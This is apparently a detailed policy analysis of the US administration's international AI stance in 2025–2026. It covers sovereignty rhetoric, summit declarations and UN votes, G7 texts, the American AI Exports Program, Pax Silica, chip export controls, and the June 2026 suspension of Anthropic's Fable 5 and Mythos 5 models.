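The administration's support for countries writing their own rules also appears to weaken when those rules cost American companies money. Helberg said in Brussels in April 2026 that the EU's regulations were pushing American companies away and that Europe was falling behind. He defended his bluntness by saying that Americans were "not politely invested", according to Nextgov's *State official to EU* (2026). European governments and an elected parliament pass these laws, and companies can choose not to sell in the EU, even if an official might object that EU law is itself supranational and imposes costs on American firms.

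Within the United States, the administration wants decisions about AI made nationally. In December 2025, Trump signed an order titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The administration had earlier supported a complete moratorium on state AI laws, according to the think tank Brookings. The usual argument for national rules is that companies should not have to follow 50 different sets of them. Supporters of international standards likewise argue that companies should not have to follow different rules in each country.

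Owning AI infrastructure may not free a country from decisions made in Washington. In June 2026, according to Brookings, the US government told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A foreign hospital or ministry that had built its services on the models would have lost access without having done anything wrong.

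Many governments had foreseen this danger. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, pointed out in February that countries often pursue AI sovereignty because they want to rely less on the United States. Some may prefer Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, whose developers publish the weights. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) argues that these models give users more control than a contract with an American provider.

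*Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, by consensusdrift, points out that Kratsios and Helberg do not quite agree on what sovereignty requires. Kratsios told countries to pursue sovereign infrastructure, data and models. Helberg called this kind of sovereignty a trap and predicted that countries would end up with small copies of last year's breakthroughs. Both men think no country should try to build everything itself, and both want partners to buy American technology. But a minister who took Kratsios's advice and supported a national AI company might be doing what Helberg warns against.

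### Rules for each sector

Sector regulation has practical advantages. Medical regulators already know how to judge medical software, and bank supervisors understand lending. Kratsios wants to update the rules these agencies already apply, so that companies can predict later changes. Sector regulation works best when the danger depends on how people use the AI. A tool needs less scrutiny when it summarises football reports than when it summarises patients' records.

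General-purpose models are harder to regulate by sector. A model that can find and exploit software flaws has that ability before anyone uses it in a particular sector, so no sector's regulator is clearly responsible. Trump seems to have partly accepted this point in June 2026, when he ordered a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before release. The examiners would look for cybersecurity and national security risks in the model itself.

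Sector rules can be international too. Banking, medicines and aviation all have international bodies that agree on standards, which national authorities then apply. Someone could agree with Kratsios about sectors and still want governments to write some of the rules together.

### The cooperation that officials accept

In his Security Council speech, Kratsios rejected centralised control and global governance by international bodies, but he also praised "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen" and called for diplomacy and deals. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* took the speech as a refusal of any sort of international oversight, which is broader than what he said. A government can refuse to obey an international regulator and still share warnings, agree on technical standards or sign a treaty about a particular weapon. The table shows roughly which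 kinds of international cooperation officials accept and which they reject.

| Kind of cooperation | US position | Where officials stated it |
|---|---|---|
| Central control of AI by international bodies | Against | Kratsios at the UN, September 2025 |
| Codes of conduct that promote "cultural agendas" | Against | AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
| Foreign rules that burden US technology companies | Against | Vance in Paris, February 2025 |
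| An alliance to protect controlled technology | For | AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
| Industry-led standards for AI agents | For | Kratsios in New Delhi, February 2026 |
| An AI system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons | For | Trump at the UN, September 2025 |
| Coordination on cyberattacks, infrastructure and deepfakes | Undecided | Helberg in Washington, June 2026 |

Trump made the biological weapons proposal in his speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2025, the day before Kratsios addressed the Security Council. He said his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. The convention, which came into force in 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors, partly because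 the United States rejected a draft inspection scheme in 2001.

AI might help by searching trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for suspicious activity. Trump did not explain how his system would work or who would run it. Governments would have to agree on what data to share and what to do when the system flagged a laboratory, and many would not trust a system that Washington alone controlled. The idea therefore seems to require the kind of shared institution that his officials usually distrust. But the institution would enforce an existing weapons ban rather than regulate AI.

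Helberg drew a similar distinction in June 2026. He said he was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies", but that the administration was discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on identifying "real-world harms". It had not yet decided, according to Nextgov. It is unclear whether such coordination would cover serious AI accidents, because they are speculative until one happens. Axios (2025) warned that the United States might be outside any global agreement on how to deal with them.

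The administration also wants other countries' rules to become more alike, as long as this happens through trade. CSIS notes that the July 2025 export order seeks worldwide adoption of American governance models as well as American technology. If the order succeeded, many countries would share rules they had never negotiated. The Atlantic Council complained that the Action Plan treated partners largely as potential customers or as obstacles. Partners that are customers have some influence, but only if they can afford to buy from other suppliers.

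### The change of tone in 2026

US officials became more willing to discuss AI rules during 2026. The shift was already visible at the New Delhi summit in February, where Kratsios rejected global governance but also called policy frameworks a necessity, as Brookings observed. The United States endorsed that summit's declaration, though it had not endorsed the one from Paris a year earlier.

The bigger change came in June, with the order on examining frontier models. Brookings wrote that the administration went from opposing any AI regulation to supporting voluntary review in "a few head-spinning weeks". In September the White House signed its voluntary accord with six AI companies and agreed to hold talks with China. By November 2026 Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails".

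None of this gives an international body authority over AI. The review scheme and the accord are domestic, and the talks with China involve only two governments, so officials can still say they reject global governance. But they now have a harder time dismissing concern about safety as an ideological fixation. If Washington wants to examine frontier models before release, other governments have reason to want to do the same with the American models their citizens use. Trump's remark does not make clear whether those governments would have any part in setting the guardrails.

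## What the United States has signed, refused and voted against

The administration has been less consistent in international forums than in its speeches. It refused to sign one AI summit declaration and endorsed the next. It let the UN General Assembly create a scientific panel on AI, then voted against appointing the panel's members. It has joined several G7 texts on AI, including some that promote the kind of code of conduct the White House criticizes.

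These forums record a government's position in different ways. The host of an AI summit circulates a declaration and lists the governments that endorse it. The G7, G20 and APEC work by consensus, so any member can insist on changes before a text is published. The UN General Assembly passes many resolutions without a vote, but any member can request a vote.

| Date | Forum and text | US action | Reason given, or main terms |
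|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2025 | Paris AI summit, declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI | Did not sign | Vance attacked heavy regulation in his speech that day |
| 17 June 2025 | G7 leaders in Kananaskis, statement on AI for prosperity | Joined | Adoption by governments and small firms, energy supply |
| 26 August 2025 | UN General Assembly, resolution creating the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue | Let it pass without a vote | None reported |
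| 1 November 2025 | APEC leaders in Gyeongju, AI initiative for 2026–2030 | Joined | Adoption, skills and infrastructure |
| 22 November 2025 | G20 leaders in Johannesburg, declaration with passages on AI | Boycotted the summit | South Africa's treatment of its white minority |
| 9 December 2025 | G7 technology ministers in Montréal, declaration | Joined | AI tools for government, quantum technology |
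| 12 February 2026 | UN General Assembly, appointment of the panel's members | Asked for a vote and voted against | "Significant overreach" by the UN |
| 19 February 2026 | New Delhi AI summit, declaration | Endorsed | Voluntary initiatives, wider access to AI |
| 29 May 2026 | G7 digital ministers in Paris, declaration | Joined | Secure AI, adoption, energy, children online |
| 17 June 2026 | G7 leaders in Evian, statement on growth with a paragraph on frontier AI | Joined | More talks on financial and cyber risks |

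### Paris and New Delhi

About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris declaration in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not. The signatories wanted AI to be inclusive and sustainable, promised to narrow the gap in access between rich and poor countries, and called for more coordination in international governance. Vance's speech is the best guide to the American objection. The British government objected for almost the opposite reason, saying the text lacked practical detail on global governance and dealt too little with national security. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that a meeting intended to build on Bletchley's work on frontier AI had instead revealed deep fractures.

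A year later the United States endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi. Its wording suits the US government much better. On security, governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policy frameworks "that enable innovation while promoting the public interest". They also promised to respect national sovereignty. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "risk", "safety" or "governance".

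The governments cautiously welcomed several new projects. They "take note" of a charter on access to AI and a network of scientific institutions, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without approving them. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the text.

MeriTalk pointed out that the United States signed alongside China, Iran and Russia. The final list of 87 countries also includes Cuba and Myanmar. Washington was evidently willing to sign a text with its adversaries as long as the text imposed no obligations.

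The simplest explanation for the change is that the text moved closer to the American position. Kratsios said in New Delhi that Vance had tried in Paris to shift the conversation from safety to opportunity. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* describes such a move away from governance and safety. It is hard to tell how much of it was due to American pressure. The Atlantic Council notes that other Western governments had also become less interested in new regulation, mainly because they hoped AI would revive their economies, and the EU was proposing to delay parts of its own AI Act.

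Timing and the host country probably mattered as well. The Paris summit took place three weeks after Trump's inauguration, when his advisers had barely begun to write an AI policy, and Vance used the summit to criticise European law. In New Delhi the administration was promoting AI exports, and refusing to sign would have annoyed India, which it wanted as a customer.

### The UN panel: consensus, then a vote

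The General Assembly created its scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on 26 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United Nations' press summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, mentions no American objection.

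The US delegation was willing to vote alone on a minor matter that day, so it could have done the same on AI. It demanded a vote on a routine resolution about cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It cast the only vote against, with 114 countries in favour and 19 abstaining. The American representative said that such cooperation duplicated other UN work and distracted the organisation from keeping the peace.

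Less than six months later, on 12 February 2026, the General Assembly voted on appointing the panel's 40 members, whom Guterres had recommended as a single list. The United States had asked for a recorded vote, and the appointments passed by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The remaining 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

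Explaining the vote, the American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She invoked national sovereignty and urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to regulate technologies that would decide "economic and strategic competition". Her delegation had made part of this argument in August about the former Soviet republics, so the vote seems to reflect a general wish for a smaller UN as well as a view about AI.

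The charge of overreach is legally weak, because the UN Charter allows the General Assembly to initiate studies on economic and social cooperation, and the panel's task is to review existing research and publish a report each year. The charge is stronger as a political concern, because the Assembly set up the Dialogue with the stated aim of strengthening global AI governance, and governments that want international rules will presumably quote the panel's findings there.

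The US representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted", which leaves open whether Washington would accept a different one. She did not say what changes would satisfy Washington. Ukraine's delegate supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian nominee, who he said had close links to Russian state institutions. Britain voted in favour and asked the panel's members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

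The reason the United States waited until February is not obvious. Kratsios gave his Security Council speech four weeks after the Assembly created the panel, so the delegation may not have had firm instructions in August. American negotiators may also have won concessions that made the resolution tolerable. Iraq's delegate, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries, said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations, though he did not say towards whom.

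The vote did not stop the panel, whose members serve until February 2029. At the same meeting, China's representative asked them to treat help for developing countries as a "core issue". Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that the United States should help shape such bodies, because China gains diplomatically from taking part even when it contributes little of substance. Taking part would, however, lend American authority to a process the administration considers illegitimate. With 117 countries in favour, the panel is unlikely to be much weaker without that authority.

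The administration also declined to back the second International AI Safety Report, published in early February 2026, as its chair, Bengio, confirmed. Like the UN panel, the report reviews existing research and has no power to make rules. But it grew out of the Bletchley summit, has British support and is not a UN project, so dislike of the UN cannot fully explain American refusals.

### G7 texts and the OECD

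The G7 texts are harder to reconcile with the administration's speeches. In their June 2025 statement, the leaders of the G7 (2025) focused on getting small firms and public services to use AI, as Washington wanted. They agreed to set up a G7 AI Network to help governments share tools. They also promised fairness and respect for human rights in public-sector AI, and said they would encourage girls to study science and mathematics. Three months later, Kratsios dismissed social equity as an ideological fixation.

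The leaders also promised to help poorer countries "in line with the United Nations Global Digital Compact". In that agreement, from September 2024, UN members had committed to creating the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The United States therefore approved a favorable reference to the compact eight months before it called the two bodies an overreach. It probably attached little importance to the reference, which appears in a single sentence about digital divides.

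Trump left the 2025 G7 summit the night before the leaders issued their AI statement, although they issued it in the name of all seven. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, nevertheless writes that Trump was there to agree to every AI commitment the G7 made at its 2018 and 2025 summits. Kirton's research group in Toronto, which scores how well members keep their promises, gave the United States 84 percent on the 2025 summit's digital commitments, against an average of 91 percent. Many of those commitments are modest, such as sharing software or publishing advice for small firms, so a high score does not show that Washington changed its policy to meet them.

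US positions on codes of conduct are also hard to reconcile. The Hiroshima AI Process, which produced the G7's 2023 code, has a voluntary scheme for AI developers to report publicly on how they identify and manage risks. The OECD runs the scheme, and the G7 leaders agreed in June 2025 to raise awareness of it. A month later, the White House criticised such codes in the AI Action Plan. Yet in May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026), including the American minister, commended a revised version of the scheme as a key platform for making risk assessments more consistent.

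The Atlantic Council's remark about an American pullback from the OECD is therefore only partly true. Washington may be less active there, but it still supports some OECD work on AI through the G7. The May declaration also credits the OECD with a discussion paper on open AI models and a tool to help small firms judge whether they are ready to use AI. The reporting scheme suits the administration fairly well, since companies describe their own practices and no international official grades them.

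The same declaration shows that the United States had become more willing to discuss the dangers of AI. The ministers recognised that malicious actors might misuse AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They planned discussions with the OECD and members of the International Network on making risk assessments easier to compare. All of this could have appeared in a Biden-era text. Wong and Fedasiuk suggest that American officials were reconsidering their light-touch approach after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could exploit previously unknown software flaws on an unprecedented scale.

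Washington was less flexible about the environment. Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* reports that AI's energy impact was a key sticking point with the United States, and that the final text covers it only in terms of energy consumption. In summer 2025, the leaders had said that greater use of AI would itself "produce negative externalities", meaning costs such as pollution that fall on other people. In 2026, the ministers instead blamed such costs on shortcomings in energy generation and resource use. They also said that AI would strain power grids "at current energy production levels", which suggests that the answer is to produce more energy. In the copy on the G7 Information Centre's website, this passage still has two stray square brackets, which negotiators use to mark words they have not yet agreed.

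### What the leaders agreed in Evian

At the Evian summit in June 2026, G7 leaders adopted nine statements, none of them about AI alone. They gave frontier AI one paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), asking finance ministers and central bankers to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks, and cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate". techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that the leaders also discussed a scheme to give trusted partners access to advanced American models. They issued no joint declaration on access, according to DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026).

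In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, the French president described a more ambitious result (Macron, 2026). He said that the need for regulation had become clear and that governments must regulate internationally. He also said the leaders had agreed to work on a platform where democracies would set common standards for frontier models, and that ministers would meet in September to finalise it.

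Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, floated an international standards forum that the United States might lead. Macron mentioned many discussions with the US administration but cited no American promise. The written text commits Washington only to further talks.

Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quotes the leaders as unanimously agreeing to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models and algorithmic systems. These words are not in the paragraph on frontier AI and may come from another of the nine statements, perhaps the one on children's safety online, where algorithms that recommend videos and posts are a central concern. If so, they are weak evidence of whether the United States would accept common standards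 for testing frontier models.

### APEC and the G20

The United States also joined the AI initiative that APEC leaders adopted in Gyeongju, South Korea, in November 2025. Bessent represented Trump, who had already gone home. The five-year initiative is meant to help members adopt AI, train people to use it and attract investment in infrastructure. China also joined, so the United States again accepted a text on AI that China had helped to negotiate.

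Three weeks later, the United States did not join the G20's Johannesburg declaration, which contained passages on AI for development. This is weak evidence of American views on AI, because Trump had boycotted the whole summit over his claims that South Africa persecutes its white minority. The administration would presumably have rejected the declaration whatever its content on AI.

The United States took over the G20 presidency on 1 December 2025 and will host the leaders in Miami in mid-December 2026. The State Department chose three themes for the year: lighter regulation, affordable and secure energy supplies, and new technologies. AI fits most clearly under new technologies, but its demand for electricity also connects it to energy. At Evian, the G7 leaders promised to use the G20, under American chairmanship, to continue their effort to reduce global trade and financial imbalances,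 but they did not ask it to take up their discussions of frontier AI.

The chair normally prepares the first draft of a G20 text, so the Miami summit is the administration's first chance to draft a leaders' statement that China, India and the EU would all have to accept. It will have a similar chance with a smaller group when it chairs the G7 in 2027.

### What predicts a signature

Four features of a text might explain the American decisions. The table compares each with the record.

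| Possible explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington accepts voluntary texts | New Delhi, APEC, the G7 | The Paris declaration was not binding either |
| Washington prefers adoption to risk | New Delhi, Kananaskis, APEC | G7 ministers discussed weapons risks in May 2026 |
| Washington opposes new bodies | The vote against the UN panel's members | It helped create the G7 AI Network |
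| Washington opposes a UN role | The explanation of vote in February 2026 | It let the August 2025 resolution pass, and did not back the non-UN safety report |

Voluntary terms seem to be nearly a requirement for US support, but they cannot explain the refusals, because none of the texts in the record would have bound the United States. Until the spring of 2026, a text's emphasis on AI adoption was a good predictor of US support. Since then the administration has been willing to discuss risks, especially from weapons and cyberattacks, but only with close allies.

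A UN role is a better predictor of American objections. On 12 February 2026 the United States voted against the UN panel's members, but it then endorsed the New Delhi declaration, dated 19 February, in which almost the same range of countries praised international cooperation on AI. Paraguay, the only other country to vote against the panel's members, also endorsed the declaration. The UN had no role in the projects announced in New Delhi, and governments could ignore any they disliked.

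The administration may object to a body's independence as much as to the UN's involvement. The United States cannot veto conclusions it dislikes from the UN scientific panel or the International AI Safety Report, but in the G7 and APEC it can block a sentence before publication, as the dispute over energy shows. An objection to independence would also explain why the administration tolerates the Hiroshima reporting scheme, in which companies assess themselves. It does not explain why the United States let an independent panel pass by consensus in August 2025, when it could easily have voted against it.

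There are only about a dozen decisions to judge from, and the host's relations with Trump may explain several of them. Miami will be a weak test of any of these explanations, since the United States is unlikely to refuse a text it drafted itself. The next AI summit, in Geneva in 2027, should be more informative, particularly if the Swiss hosts want to address safety.

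## Exports, alliances and chip controls at State and Commerce

US decisions about who may buy chips and use models have affected what people can do with AI much more than the declarations American diplomats signed or refused in 2025 and 2026, which had little effect. The administration prefers to exert influence through such decisions. It wants as many countries as possible to build on American technology, while keeping the most advanced technology away from China and other adversaries.

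These aims conflict. A Chinese company may end up using chips sold to a data centre in Malaysia, but if Washington blocks the sale, the Malaysian buyer may turn to Huawei. The Biden administration worried more about Chinese access to the chips. The Trump administration at first worried more about losing buyers to Huawei, but by November 2026 it had moved partway back towards the Biden position.

### How the American AI Exports Program works

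Trump created the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 with Executive Order 14320. Each export package is meant to be a complete "stack", meaning all the layers of technology behind an AI service. Many governments could buy each layer separately but lack the engineers to make them work together.

Commerce first asked for public comments on the American AI Exports Program in an October 2025 Federal Register notice. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* (2025) gives 28 November as the deadline for comments. Commerce issued the formal call for proposals on 1 April 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) lists the layers that every package had to cover: hardware, data preparation systems, models, security, and applications for particular uses. Companies had until 30 June to apply as consortia.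 They had to explain which markets they wanted to enter, how the business would work, what federal help they wanted and how the United States would benefit.

A later Federal Register notice calls these groups "pre-set" consortia. They are standing teams that do not need to have a buyer in mind. American officials add their packages to a menu for foreign governments and companies. The Commerce Department planned a second route for "on-demand" consortia, which form around a particular deal and supply only the layers the buyer needs. On-demand applications were due to open on 30 November 2026.

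Commerce checks that each application is complete and then consults the State Department, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and OSTP. Commerce received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel, an assistant secretary of commerce, told a congressional hearing that this was probably three times his staff's estimate, according to IANS's *US steps up AI, minerals race against China*.

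On 16 November 2026 Commerce named the first 33 consortia in the programme, which was by then called the American SI Exports Program because of Trump's order on vocabulary. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, describes one of the packages, in which Salesforce offers AI agents that run on its cloud system, use its own or other companies' models, and rely on a product called Informatica to manage the customer's data. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* lists only 19 lead companies, because several lead more than one consortium.

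A consortium that wins a place on the menu gets priority for federal financing and help from American diplomats in finding buyers. Baker Botts also expects faster reviews of export licences (*U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, 2026). The financing probably matters most to poorer buyers, since a large data centre costs billions of dollars. The consortium still has to negotiate the sale, obtain a licence where BIS requires one, and install the system.

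Commerce has few people to promote exports. Its Foreign Commercial Service has about 200 staff and works in roughly a third of US diplomatic posts. Fogel told Congress that these posts covered about 95 percent of the world economy, so most of the countries they don't cover must be small or poor. Kratsios worries most about poor countries falling behind on AI.

### Help for buyers, and the deals so far

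The programmes that Kratsios announced in New Delhi in February 2026 are meant to address developing countries' lack of money and technical skill. Treasury's World Bank fund and several American lenders are to help with financing. The US Tech Corps, a new branch of the Peace Corps, is to send volunteers with technical backgrounds to countries that buy American systems. Kratsios told Ratna that the volunteers might help farmers apply water and fertiliser more precisely, make hospitals more efficient or put public services online.

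He also announced the National Champions Initiative, under which Commerce will include a partner country's leading AI companies in the package that country buys. For example, an Indian company might supply the speech models while the rest of the system runs on American chips. NewsX's *U.S. Promotes AI Sovereignty, Adoption, And Exports At India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reproduces the American release, which gives no amounts for the World Bank fund and no target number of volunteers.

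Commerce's announcements about the programme up to late November 2026 name sellers but no foreign buyer. Governments have negotiated the large deals directly with each other. On 23 November, a week after naming the consortia, Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar by the end of 2028. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 100,000 will go to QAI, the country's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres that American companies run there. The deal limits who can access the chips, physically or over the internet, and requires operators to check who their customers are. BIS is to monitor compliance. Commerce did not describe the deal as a sale under the Exports Program.

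Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could end up approving deals that industry would pursue anyway, and they want the administration to use it as economic statecraft. Their worry seems justified, because Microsoft and IBM already sell worldwide and need little diplomatic help to find buyers. Federal money would do more good in a country that would otherwise buy a Chinese system, or none. Commerce could show it was doing this by publishing which buyers received financing and what other offers they had.

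### Pax Silica and the technology agreements

The State Department's main contribution is Pax Silica, the supply-chain coalition that Helberg launched in Washington in December 2025. In the founding declaration, which is not legally binding, governments promised to cooperate on everything AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres. They also wanted to rely less on suppliers that might use their position to coerce them.

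The early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined in January 2026, and India in February. Japan contributes chemicals and machines for chip factories, South Korea contributes memory chips, and the Gulf states contribute cheap energy and a lot of money to invest. The members most want to avoid depending on China, which dominates the processing of several critical minerals. By July 2026 the State Department had also concluded more than 28 bilateral agreements on such minerals, an official said at the hearing where Fogel spoke.

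At the coalition's second summit, in Washington on 25 June 2026, Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity. He said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction, and connected the declaration to his idea of "innovation sovereignty". Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said more than 20 countries supported the initiative. He also wanted to "dispel the myth of AI global governance" at the UN and at the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China has proposed, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

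The declaration is itself a shared international position on how to regulate AI. The United States wrote it for a group of countries it chose, and those that disagreed could stay away without being outvoted. It is therefore weak evidence that most governments prefer light regulation. But it could influence laws if its supporters take it seriously, and a parliament considering strict rules might be told that its government had already promised the United States something else.

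The administration also signed technology agreements with individual allies. Trump and British Prime Minister Keir Starmer signed the first, on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology, in September 2025. Agreements with Japan and South Korea followed in late October. These two also cover biotechnology, space and fusion energy, and include plans to promote AI exports jointly. All three agreements include cooperation between the countries' AI testing institutes, and none is legally binding.

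In December 2025 Washington suspended work on the British agreement because American negotiators were unhappy with Britain's position on trade, including its digital services tax and food standards, neither of which has much to do with AI. An ally that relies on such an agreement for joint research has to expect that Washington may use it as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

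The exports policy replaced a stricter Biden administration plan, the diffusion rule, issued a week before Trump's inauguration. It required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) explains that the rule aimed to keep large clusters of chips in places with a low risk of diversion or misuse, and to require strict security when companies stored the weights of the most advanced models abroad.

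Eighteen close allies would have had almost unrestricted access, while China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes would have had none. Every other country would have been in a middle group, each with a cap on its total computing power. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares this with Allied rationing in the First World War and lists India, Israel, Poland and the UAE in the middle group. A company in a middle-group country could have escaped the cap by passing a security certification, which would have given it access to more than six times the computing power otherwise allowed for its entire country.

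Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but BIS announced just before then that it would not enforce it. Kratsios later told Ratna that the approach had treated partners as "second-tier actors", cutting them off from the best technology and cutting American companies off from customers. BIS kept its older controls, which required licences for chips going to China and most of the Middle East. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, it also warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American law, and that exporters should be suspicious of data centres that trained models for Chinese companies.

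### Selling H200 chips to China

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. In January 2026 BIS began to review export license applications for the chip case by case, instead of presuming that it would deny them. The conditions for approval included testing the chips in the United States and ensuring enough supply for American buyers. Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell chips to China.

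The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, the chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier controls. Supporters argued that selling the H200 to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers away from Huawei. Critics replied that Chinese companies would use the chips to catch up while Huawei improved its own. The sales could slow Huawei's progress and also speed up Chinese AI, so both sides may be right. A BIS licence does not guarantee a sale, because Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

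### The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres

Chinese companies that could not import a chip could still rent one over the internet. Controls on shipments to China did not prevent this because the chips stayed in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS issued a rule to close this gap on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later.

BIS measures a chip's computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to a company from China, Macau or another restricted country. TechCrunch put that threshold at about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard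 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The threshold is low for frontier AI. A cluster at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would need about two years to perform 10²⁶ 8-bit operations, the number in Biden's 2023 order. A company would find it difficult to train a large model below the threshold by renting smaller amounts from several data centres, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" centres that share work.

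According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the BIS control covers not only direct customers but also firms outside China that train models for a Chinese company, and foreign subsidiaries with a Chinese parent. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use. Chips already installed may need new authorisation if the data centre starts using them for a restricted customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

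BIS also imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly. The exemption applies to the destination, so an American operator that rented a large cluster to a Chinese company would presumably still need a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes separate terms for the UAE, where only transactions among approved companies are exempt, and new limits on foreign chip designers that will immediately disrupt some Israeli firms.

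| | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Data-centre rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason to require a licence | Any export, with exceptions for close allies | A restricted company as customer, or a risky destination |
| Limit on computing power | A cap for each middle-group country | 12 million TPP for restricted customers of one data centre or a linked group |
| Model weights | Licences for the most advanced closed models | No control |
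| American operators | Could apply for a general authorisation | Exempt in five countries if they report monthly |
| Enforcement | BIS never enforced it | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The new rule is narrower than the old one, and most allies can buy chips without a licence. But the administration has revived two of its predecessor's ideas, that a country's location can make it risky and that suppliers should know who uses the chips. The rule also fits poorly with the H200 policy, because Washington can cut off a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia but cannot recover chips after they reach China. The administration might answer that it reviews each H200 sale before licensing it, while the rentals had received no review.

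BIS said that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council, which is not something an agency usually says about its own rule. The wording could mean that Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wanted tighter controls than Lutnick, whose department earns political credit from chip exports. It could also just mean that the White House chose Treasury for its experience with investment rules and sanctions. The attribution shows that Treasury now has a strong influence on chip policy, but it does not establish what, if anything, Lutnick objected to.

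### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the government used export controls on AI models themselves. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. It had released Fable 5 to the public that week. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, with added safeguards that block certain requests about cybersecurity and biology.

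A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The White House was probably also involved in the decision. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had to convince White House officials it could stop people from bypassing the safeguards.

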